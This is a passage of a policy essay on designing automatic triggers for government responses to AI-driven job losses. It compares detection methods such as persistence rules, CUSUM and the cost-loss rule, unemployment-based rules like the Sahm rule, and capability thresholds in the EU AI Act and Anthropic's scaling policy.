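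A persistence rule removes nearly all of these false alarms by requiring the indicator to stay above the level for, say, six months. But if losses double every year, they rise from 2.5% to about 3.5% while the government waits. With a two-year lead time, the policy then starts when 14% of jobs have been lost. To be on time, the government has to lower the level to 1.8%, so that the six months end as losses reach 2.5%. The lower level causes a different kind of false alarm, because losses that settle permanently at 2% will now fire the trigger.

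On the linear path, six months add only half a point, so requiring persistence does little harm. It does the most harm on the paths where time is shortest.

The 3.5% figure is also a best case, because it ignores the noise that the rule is meant to handle. One reading below 2.5% restarts the six-month count. When the true share is 3%, each reading has an 84% chance of being above 2.5%, but six in a row are above it only 35% of the time. Averaging the last six monthly readings avoids the restarts. On the yearly doubling path, the average passes 2.5% when the true share is about 2.9%, roughly two and a half months late. However, one extreme reading can shift the average a lot.

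Neither method corrects a lasting error. When the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI, reported adoption jumped and stayed high, and a persistence rule would have treated the increase as real.

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, gives an example in which a simple rule detects a change 60 readings after it happens, which would be five years for an indicator published monthly. A lower threshold would speed up detection but also set off a false alarm at the 112th reading, before the change.

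A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does better by adding up small pieces of evidence. Suppose 1 worker in 1,000 normally loses their job to AI each month, and the government wants to detect a rise to 2. Each month it subtracts 1.5 from the reading and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. The trigger fires when the total reaches 2. That takes four months if the figure rises to 2 and stays there, and two months if it rises to 3 and stays there. If the figure rises to 3 for a single month and then returns to 1, the total reaches only 1.5 before falling back to zero. A six-month persistence rule would take six months to fire after either lasting rise.

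*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports a proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms are kept very rare. The proof applies to a sudden change from one known pattern to another. Gradual displacement has no single moment of change, so CUSUM would be a reasonable choice for a job-loss trigger, but not provably the best.

A government can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen suggest, as an example, calling a trend a strong signal if a result that clear would appear by chance less than 5% of the time, and a weak one if the chance is as high as 25%. When they wrote, the Dutch programme had set no such cut-offs and checked only whether a trend existed. A weak signal may be enough to start research and preparation, while large investments normally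 need a strong one. For job losses, a government could start drafting rules and hiring a small team after a single reading above 2.5%, but wait for confirmation before the main spending. It would then be preparing during the months that a persistence rule otherwise wastes.

### Acting without knowing the path

Suppose a precaution costs C, and going without it costs an extra amount A if the harm arrives. If the probability of harm is p, the expected cost of doing nothing is p × A. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than that, so the rule is to act when

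p > C / A

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, a response costs $60. If a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each, failing to respond costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could be false.

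If false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings, forecasters should wait for a higher probability before issuing one, as Roulston and Smith show. In one version of their model, the share of people who respond to a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so warnings issued at low probabilities get little response. When the precaution costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58% instead of nearly zero. That happens to be close to the 60% threshold that the UK's weather service was using for its early warnings of severe weather. The best threshold depends on how quickly false alarms make people stop responding, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood.

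An automatic trigger depends less on people's patience with false alarms, because payments go out whether or not anyone believes the warning. But legislators who have paid for two false alarms may repeal it. That risk is a reason to set the trigger somewhat higher than the cost-loss rule alone implies, especially for an expensive policy that needs continued political support.

To use the rule for job loss, a government can assign a probability to each path. These probabilities have to come largely from judgement because early data fit several curves almost equally well. In the made-up example below, AI has displaced 2.5% of jobs so far, the harm limit is 10%, and the programme takes two years to build.

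| Path | Probability | Jobs displaced in one year | Jobs displaced in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one point a year | 50% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Slow S-curve (k = 0.44) | 30% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Exponential, doubling yearly | 12% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Fast S-curve (k = 1) | 8% | 5.6% | 15% |

If the government starts now instead of next year, the programme will also be running during the third year from now. Losses are above 10% throughout that year on the exponential path and the fast S-curve, so there is a 12% + 8% = 20% chance that the programme will be needed then. Suppose running it for a year costs $2 billion, and going without it in a year of heavy losses does $20 billion of damage. The critical probability is 2/20, or 10%, so the government should start now. If running it for a year cost $5 billion, the critical probability would be 25% and the government should wait.

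The probability-weighted average forecast across the four paths is 8.4% displacement in three years, which is below the limit. A government that acted on that average would wrongly wait, despite a one-in-five chance of being badly late.

Under the rule, the government should sometimes act before any signal appears. If the critical probability is 3% and there is a 5% chance that a sudden jump will push losses past the limit in the third year, the government should start now even if the indicator is at zero.

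### The value of waiting

The cost-loss rule as applied above doesn't account for money that a government can't get back. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in a 1994 textbook why such costs can make it worth waiting, even when an investment looks profitable today. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the firm avoids the loss it would make if the price fell. Building today therefore gives up an option that is worth more than the immediate profit.

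The option to wait can be valuable. In simulations, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that it can be best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. The option is worth less when delay is expensive. In Pindyck's example, a firm that could build the factory for less than $642 should do so at once, because it would lose more in sales by waiting than it would gain in protection.

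Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that a policy's costs may be irreversible, which favours waiting, but the damage it prevents may also be irreversible, which favours acting early. His example is a choice between adopting a pollution policy now, with costs of $2 billion and expected benefits of $2.5 billion, and waiting ten years to learn whether the damage from pollution is high or low.

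| Case | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution clears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| The government can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy | Act now | $98 million |

Longer unemployment benefits resemble the last case, because a government can stop paying them. A network of training colleges is closer to the basic example. The damage from job loss can also last, like pollution that clears slowly from the air. In Levy Yeyati's model, some displaced workers never return to the labour force.

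In the cost-loss rule, the value of waiting is part of C, the cost of acting now. If starting the programme in the earlier example also meant giving up an option worth $3 billion, the cost would rise from $2 billion to $5 billion and the critical probability from 10% to 25%, so a 20% chance of heavy losses would no longer justify starting.

But the option to wait is valuable only if it brings information in time to use it. In the table of four paths, a year's delay would separate the fast paths, which would reach 5% or more, from the slow ones, which would stay near 3.5%. By then it would be too late to stay under the limit on the fast paths. On a threshold path, another year of flat job figures would reveal almost nothing, so a government that waited would lose a year and learn little. The same wait would be more useful if the government watched AI's price or reliability.

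### Planning several switching points in advance

In practice the government has several possible policies, not the one policy and one trigger assumed so far. The policies have different lead times, and using one can make another easier or harder. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a method for planning a sequence of policies, with water management in the Rhine Delta as the test case.

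Planners first define success, for example no floods and enough fresh water. They then work out when each policy would stop meeting that standard under a range of scenarios, and call this its "sell-by date". Next they draw something like a metro map, in which each line is a policy and each station is a sell-by date, where the government has to change to another line. They choose a preferred route and decide what to monitor and which readings will trigger a change. They also list immediate actions that will keep the other routes open.

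In the Rhine example, the existing management of the delta's main freshwater lake would probably be good enough for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten more. The government could therefore delay larger works, such as raising the lake's water level, as long as it kept them possible.

For AI and jobs, a route might start with longer unemployment benefits, then move to retraining and then to public jobs. The table gives the trigger for each, using the same 10% limit and illustrative lead times.

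| Policy | Lead time | Trigger on the linear path | Trigger if losses double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | 1 month | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Retraining programme | 2 years | 8% | 2.5% |
| Public jobs programme | 3 years | 7% | 1.3% |

The public jobs programme has the lowest trigger because it takes longest to build, although it is the policy most governments would want to use last. Few legislatures would approve hiring for it when AI had displaced 1.3% of jobs. Under the pathways method, the government could split the policy in two. It would pass the law, choose the projects and design the payment system early, at a small fraction of the total cost. If that reduced the remaining lead time to one year, the main trigger on the yearly doubling path would rise from 1.3% to 5%. If job losses levelled off before then, the government would lose only the cost of preparation.

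The method suits slow change better than fast change. Haasnoot and colleagues need only roughly correct dates, such as a sell-by date that is probably 50 years away but could be as near as 40 or as far as 60. When they estimated dates for the Rhine, they also assumed that climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. In the four-path example, losses could rise from 2.5% to the 10% limit in just under two years or in seven and a half. No fixed date would be roughly right for both, so a government would have to recalculate its switching points whenever a new reading changed its estimate of how fast losses were rising. Water planners in the Netherlands review their plans every six years, and on the faster paths the whole rise would fit between two reviews.

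## Trigger rules in law and in proposals

Governments have used triggers for decades, and politicians, think tanks and AI companies have now proposed new ones for AI. Most of them are tied to the unemployment rate, which rises only after firms have cut jobs, so how well they work depends on how fast the cuts come.

### Extended Benefits

The Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment payments in hard-hit states. Its basic test compares the insured unemployment rate with its earlier levels. States can opt in to a second test, described in People's Policy Project's *States should activate extended benefit triggers* (2021). That test requires the three-month average of the total unemployment rate to be above 6.5% and above 110% of its level in the same months of at least one of the previous two years.

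The programme usually starts late or not at all. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, attribute this to its strict thresholds and states' freedom to refuse the looser test. In the Great Recession, national unemployment did not exceed 6.5% until October 2008, ten months after the recession began. Congress had already passed an emergency extension in June.

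The basic test also misses jobless people who don't claim benefits. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, claims in 2026 have not risen in line with unemployment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75% of potentially eligible people had not applied. If only a quarter of eligible people apply, the insured rate reaches 5% when about 20% of covered workers are jobless and eligible. More people apply in a recession, so the real gap would be smaller, but the test would still understate unemployment.

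The programme does respond to a sudden shock. It switched on in Minnesota on 3 May 2020 and in all but one of the other states that year, according to the Russell Sage Foundation paper.

Because of the look-back, the programme would switch off too early after a sudden, lasting loss of jobs. Suppose AI pushes a state's unemployment rate from 4.5% to 8% and it stays there. For two years, 8% is well above at least one of the earlier rates used for comparison, so workers get longer benefits. In the third year both comparison rates are also 8%, so the programme switches off although workers' prospects have not improved.

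### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule in 2019 to start stimulus payments automatically. It is triggered when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. No law uses it, but many economists follow it as a sign that a recession has begun.

The Sahm rule has a good record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) reports that it fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. In 1959 and 1969 it fired before the recession started. It fired without a recession in November 1976, and again in July 2024, when the unemployment average was 0.53 percentage points above its low. DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* notes that by April 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, had not declared one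 for 2024 or 2025.

Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for work. Econbrowser's *Three episodes of the Sahm rule triggered* (2024) finds that in 2001 and 2008 the Sahm rule was triggered mostly because the number of unemployed people had grown, and labour force growth contributed little. In 2024 about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, while layoffs were lower than before the pandemic.

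The same distinction would cause trouble with AI. Graduates who can't find a first job count as new entrants, so an official who dismissed a rise in unemployment because it came from new entrants might be ignoring the clearest effect AI has had so far.

### The case against firing early

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2022) tested whether automatic rules would have done better than Congress at extending unemployment benefits. They simulated the working lives of individuals in every state from 2001 to 2015 under 18 sets of rules. Some sets extend benefits only when a state's unemployment rate passes fixed levels, for example giving 26 extra weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. Others add a trigger that extends benefits in every state for six months as soon as the national Sahm rule is met.

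They also compared a national Sahm trigger with separate ones for each state. After the national trigger fired, a state's unemployment rate rose by at least another percentage point within six months in about half of cases, and it fell in none. The state triggers often fired even though unemployment then stayed flat or fell, partly because early estimates for single states are unreliable.

Adding the Sahm trigger meant that, whatever the other settings, the average extra week of benefits went to someone in a healthier labour market, because the trigger can fire when unemployment is very low but has started to rise. Congress's improvised extensions provided about as many weeks as the more generous automatic rules and concentrated them in weaker labour markets. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues therefore conclude that these extensions compare well with the common proposals.

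An early trigger is meant to pay people while the labour market is still fairly healthy, though, so it is bound to score worse on this measure of targeting. Without one, workers who have already been unemployed for months when a recession starts would run out of benefits before any level-based rule was triggered.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also point out that Congress's averages leave out sudden losses of benefits. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014 the extra weeks available fell from as many as 67 to none. Workers who don't know whether payments will continue can't plan their spending or their job search. Gruber told MIT News that such uncertainty "is costly to people" (Dizikes 2022, *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*). He accepts that a lower threshold brings more false alarms because help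 might arrive a month sooner.

Automating the emergency extensions would cost almost nothing beyond what Congress has spent on them anyway. But the Congressional Budget Office has to compare a proposal with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions, so an automatic rule looks like new spending. Gruber thinks this is why Congress never passes one.

Critics dispute the comparison. AEI, a Washington think tank that favours smaller government, concluded that the permanent triggers proposed by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet would have greatly expanded federal payments had they applied in the Great Recession and the pandemic. The cost therefore depends on how generous the automatic rule is.

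The simulation is a weaker guide for AI than for recessions. Both recessions it replays raised unemployment quickly enough for everyone to see an emergency, but Congress might not see one if AI progresses slowly. Congress could also improvise in those recessions only because the offices and payment systems already existed, and a new retraining programme would not have them.

### Proposals written for AI

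The most detailed proposal comes from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models. Its Economic Policy Framework, published in June, ties policies to three levels of US unemployment.

At about 5%, it recommends preparing with wage insurance for people who move to worse-paid jobs, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, and investment accounts that would eventually cover every working-age adult. At about 10%, it adds longer unemployment insurance, help for particular industries, and payments for people who have exhausted their benefits or never found a first job. Above any historical peak, it lists ideas for further study, including a basic income and new taxes on AI use or capital.

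Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* defends the choice of unemployment as the indicator, arguing that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the strongest single sign that much of society is missing out on the gains. The framework adds that governments should also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but it sets no threshold for any of them.

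The framework also gives no persistence period and no lead times. Its third tier has no numerical threshold, and "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. The framework can show which policies belong together without these details, but a law would need them.

The investment accounts in the first tier avoid the problem. They take years to grow, so Anthropic wants to start them before any disruption is visible. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution with a long lead time should be taken early.

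Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was then running for Congress, chose other indicators. His AI Dividend plan, launched in April 2026, would pay Americans directly and fund training and AI oversight. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* reports that he compares it to fire insurance. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists the triggers as a sustained fall in labour force participation, falling pay in affected sectors, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth, but he gives no numbers for them.

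Any one of the three conditions would trigger the plan, so it could detect losses that never show up as unemployment. It would also produce more false alarms than a single condition would. If each indicator had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in about 14% of years.

American labour force participation has been falling since about 2000, largely because the population is ageing, so a rule based on the overall rate could be triggered without AI. Limiting the rule to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of that effect. Wages are harder to interpret. In the organisation model of Imas and colleagues, they fall before a sudden loss of jobs and would give a warning, but in Korinek and Suh's model they rise for decades first.

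How far in advance the government must prepare for the dividend depends on how it is funded. Bores proposes a tax on commercial AI use and government rights to buy shares in leading AI firms, which would pay off only if those firms became extremely valuable. He says the government must get these rights before the firms have captured the gains. The government could therefore wait for a trigger before making payments, but it would need to acquire the rights earlier.

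The centrist think tank Third Way would use layoffs instead. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, call for a national unemployment system with automatic triggers that expand support "when layoffs spike", but they don't set a threshold. A layoff trigger would respond early if firms dismissed many people at once. But in autumn 2026 layoffs were at record lows while hiring was weak, so the trigger would miss the reduced hiring through which AI appears to be lowering employment now.

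### How the unemployment rules would perform

The table uses the simple model of job loss from earlier to estimate how many months after the start of the fast losses each rule would fire. It assumes that AI displaces 7% of jobs, displaced workers take a year on average to find new ones, and unemployment would otherwise stay at 4.5%. In the third row, half of the losses fall in one bad year and the rest are spread evenly over the nine years around it. The Wyden column refers to the October 2026 bill that would extend benefits to 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment.

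| Path of the 7% loss | Peak unemployment | Sahm rule | Extended Benefits (6.5% test) | Wyden bill (8.5%) | Anthropic's second tier (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 5.2% | never | never | never | never |
| S-curve, 10% to 90% in five years | 5.9% | never | never | never | never |
| Half of it within one year | 6.9% | month 4 | month 10 | never | never |
| All of it within six months | 10.0% | month 2 | month 3 | month 4 | month 6 |

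On the five-year S-curve, unemployment ends up 1.4 points higher but never rises by more than about 0.42 points in any 12 months, so even the Sahm rule is not triggered. The result is close, because with 9% of jobs displaced, the Sahm rule would just be triggered on both slow paths, though no other rule would be.

A government might accept that the rules do not trigger in the first two rows, since unemployment of 5.9% is not an emergency. But millions of people would still have lost their jobs, and under the rules based on unemployment they would get nothing beyond ordinary benefits, however long each person's search lasts.

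The last column shows a problem with Anthropic's second tier, at which the company would support regulations and incentives, applied to every firm, that slow displacement. On the six-month path, unemployment reaches 10% just as the last of the 7% lose their jobs, so no displacement remains to slow. Such a policy would help only if the total loss were much larger. If 14% of jobs were lost within a year, unemployment would still reach 10% in the sixth month, but half of the losses would be yet to come.

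Representative Casar's bill raises its tax on large AI companies as unemployment rises, rather than setting a single cut-off. A false alarm would do little harm, because a small rise in unemployment brings only a small tax increase. The public jobs the bill would pay for would still take years to organise, and on the fast paths most of the money would arrive after the damage.

### Deciding whether AI caused the losses

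An unemployment trigger fires whatever caused the unemployment. This works well for extending benefits, because laid-off workers need income whether AI or a recession caused the layoffs. A tax on automation, or a rule that slows it, would make little sense during an ordinary recession, so triggers for those policies have to include a test of the cause.

That is difficult even inside one firm. Suppose a company's sales fall as it installs AI. It would have cut 50 jobs because of the fall in sales alone and 60 because of AI alone, but with both it cuts 100. AI accounts for 50 of the cuts if the firm counts the fall in sales first and 60 if it counts AI first. If firms wait for downturns to automate, such overlap will be common.

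Employers also have reasons to misreport. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes Meta's dismissal of 8,000 employees in May 2026, which the company attributed to a shift towards AI, and notes that some observers see such announcements as "AI washing" to cover earlier over-hiring. A trigger would add new reasons, since firms would report fewer AI job cuts if the number could set off a tax on AI, and more if it brought dismissed workers extra help.

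In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which the Senate referred to committee. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. The count of unfilled posts matters because most of AI's effect on jobs so far seems to be on hiring.

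The bill sets no threshold and prescribes no response, so it would create an indicator without a trigger. Starting with an indicator is sensible, because policymakers could learn from several years of reports how noisy the figures are before any money depended on them. The count of layoffs that employers voluntarily attribute to AI fell in October 2026 to about a tenth of its earlier monthly average. A trigger tied to that count could have switched on and off within weeks without any known change in what AI was doing.

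### When people stop looking for work

The unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. Suppose that out of 100 people aged 25 to 54, 80 have jobs and 7 are looking, so the rate is 7/87, or 8.0%. If two of the seven stop looking, the rate falls to 5/85, or 5.9%, and a trigger set at 6.5% would switch off.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, suggests a remedy in *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks*. A tier of extra benefits would end only if unemployment fell below the tier's threshold and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job had risen by 0.2 percentage points over three months. In the example, that share is still 80%, so the benefits would continue.

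The rule suits a recession, where jobs eventually come back. After a permanent loss of jobs, the share might settle at a lower level and never rise by 0.2 points in three months, in which case the temporary benefits would continue indefinitely. Indefinite benefits may be the right policy then, but legislators should choose them deliberately.

A pandemic-era bill described in Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic 'triggers'* used a different safeguard. Its payments would have ended only after a state's three-month average unemployment rate had dropped below 7.5% and the national average was below 5.5% and had fallen for two months in a row. This guards against ending payments after one good reading, but it offers no protection when the rate falls because people have stopped looking for work.

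### The case for a general safety net

Some economists would drop AI-specific triggers altogether. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, says that nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so the government should repair unemployment insurance, which already covers every industry. For example, a subsidy for radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them would have gone to an occupation that is still growing. The essay says "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", referring to the American programme for workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports.

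This argument is strong for income support. A general rule doesn't require proof of what caused the shock, and the system that would pay the money already exists. The rule would also apply if the next shock had nothing to do with AI.

However, unemployment insurance leaves out many of the people likely to be harmed. Equitable Growth notes that it generally excludes the self-employed and new graduates, who lack a work record. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay benefits for at most 12 weeks, and some states replace less than 15% of the average weekly wage. Congress could change these rules without knowing how AI will progress, so they are good candidates for action without a trigger.

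A general safety net also leaves open what to do if the jobs never return. Limiting benefits to 52 weeks makes sense if people can usually find work in that time. If AI could do most new jobs too, as Korinek and Suh fear, a longer search would not help, and the government would need a policy with a different purpose, which would probably take much longer to prepare.

### Rules based on capability

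Rules triggered by what AI can do, or by the resources used to build it, could in principle take effect before any jobs are lost. The two most important such rules were written for safety and don't mention employment.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.

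Computing power is easy to measure without large errors, and a training total can't fall back below the threshold, so the rule needs no persistence period. A developer also knows months ahead how much computing it plans to use. The weakness is that the same capability takes less computing every year. If better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later and fall outside the presumption. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate a smaller model individually, but it has to notice the problem first.

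The other rule is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress.

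The second route applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic relied on expectation when it announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. In an amended filing for its share sale, it attributed the decision to future models and the overall rate of progress, not to observations of current models. The response is to record AI development more closely, use AI systems to search for security threats, do more safety testing, and produce reports that outsiders review.

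The next two tables compare the rules. "None given" means that the published proposal doesn't specify one.

| Rule | Indicator and level | Persistence | Response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | Insured rate of 5% or total rate above 6.5%, plus a look-back | 13-week or 3-month average | Up to 13 or 20 more weeks of benefits | About 3 weeks |
| Sahm rule | National unemployment 0.5 points above its 12-month low | 3-month average | None in law; designed for stimulus payments | None given |
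| Anthropic's framework | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | None given | Preparation, then income support, then redistribution | None given |
| AI Dividend | Participation, pay, or productivity without jobs; no levels | "Sustained" fall in participation | Direct payments, training, AI oversight | None given |
| Third Way's plan | A spike in layoffs; no level | None given | Wider unemployment insurance | None given |
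| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | Not needed | Safety duties for the developer | Two weeks to notify |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Progress at twice the baseline pace, observed or expected | Trend likely to speed up further | Monitoring, security, reports | None given |

| Rule | Path it suits | Path that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Benefits | A jump that reverses, as in a recession | A slow rise, or a jump that lasts more than two years |
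| Sahm rule | A jump, or a very fast S-curve | Unemployment rising by less than half a point a year |
| Anthropic's framework | A large, fast loss of jobs | Slow displacement, or a threshold path for policies that take years to build |
| AI Dividend | A slow decline in work or pay | A jump before the funding is in place |
| Third Way's plan | A jump in dismissals | Gradual loss through reduced hiring |
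| EU AI Act | Steady growth driven by computing power | Progress driven by better methods |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Exponential or faster growth in capability | A jump that nobody forecast |

### Firing on a forecast

The case for acting on expected progress is that a change of pace takes months to observe. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months, and AI's help with research cuts that to two. After four months, the best model's horizon is four times its starting value instead of twice. METR's error interval for one model can span a factor of about four, and the horizon takes eight months to get that far above the old trend. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. Several readings together would show the change sooner, but a rule that requires proof would still trigger late if progress sped up, which is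 when delay does the most harm.

Anthropic warned in its October filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added in a 2 November revision that such a delay had already happened.

Observation was also inconclusive. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

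METR's broader assessment in November did not settle the matter. Over 11 weeks, its team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, and its central estimate was about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The central estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

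Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. With estimates both above and below a factor of two, a rule that required observed doubling would have let the company argue either way for months. The actual rule also counted expected doubling, which settled the question in favour of acting.

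It also made the decision much harder to check. An outsider with access to the data can recalculate an observed speed-up, as METR did when it arrived at 1.97, but an expected speed-up depends on the company's own forecast. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify particular future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

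The word "expect" is also vague. If it means a probability above 50%, a 30% chance of a dangerous acceleration would not trigger the rule, though the cost-loss rule might count it as ample reason to act. Writing a probability threshold into the rule would fix that. Anthropic could also give METR dated forecasts, so that METR could later report how accurate they were without publishing them. This would not verify a decision when it was made, but it would create a record of whether a company repeatedly triggered the rule too early or too late.

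Legislators could copy the idea for jobs and start a programme when an official body expects unemployment to pass some level within the programme's lead time. Such a rule would avoid the years lost by waiting for unemployment to rise, but it would be only as reliable as the forecast. Forecasts of rapid job loss have mostly been too high so far, so relying on an alarmed forecaster would bring false alarms, while relying on a cautious one could delay the programme too long. The Congressional Budget Office expects unemployment to fall, so a trigger tied to its projections would stay off until the office revised its view of AI.
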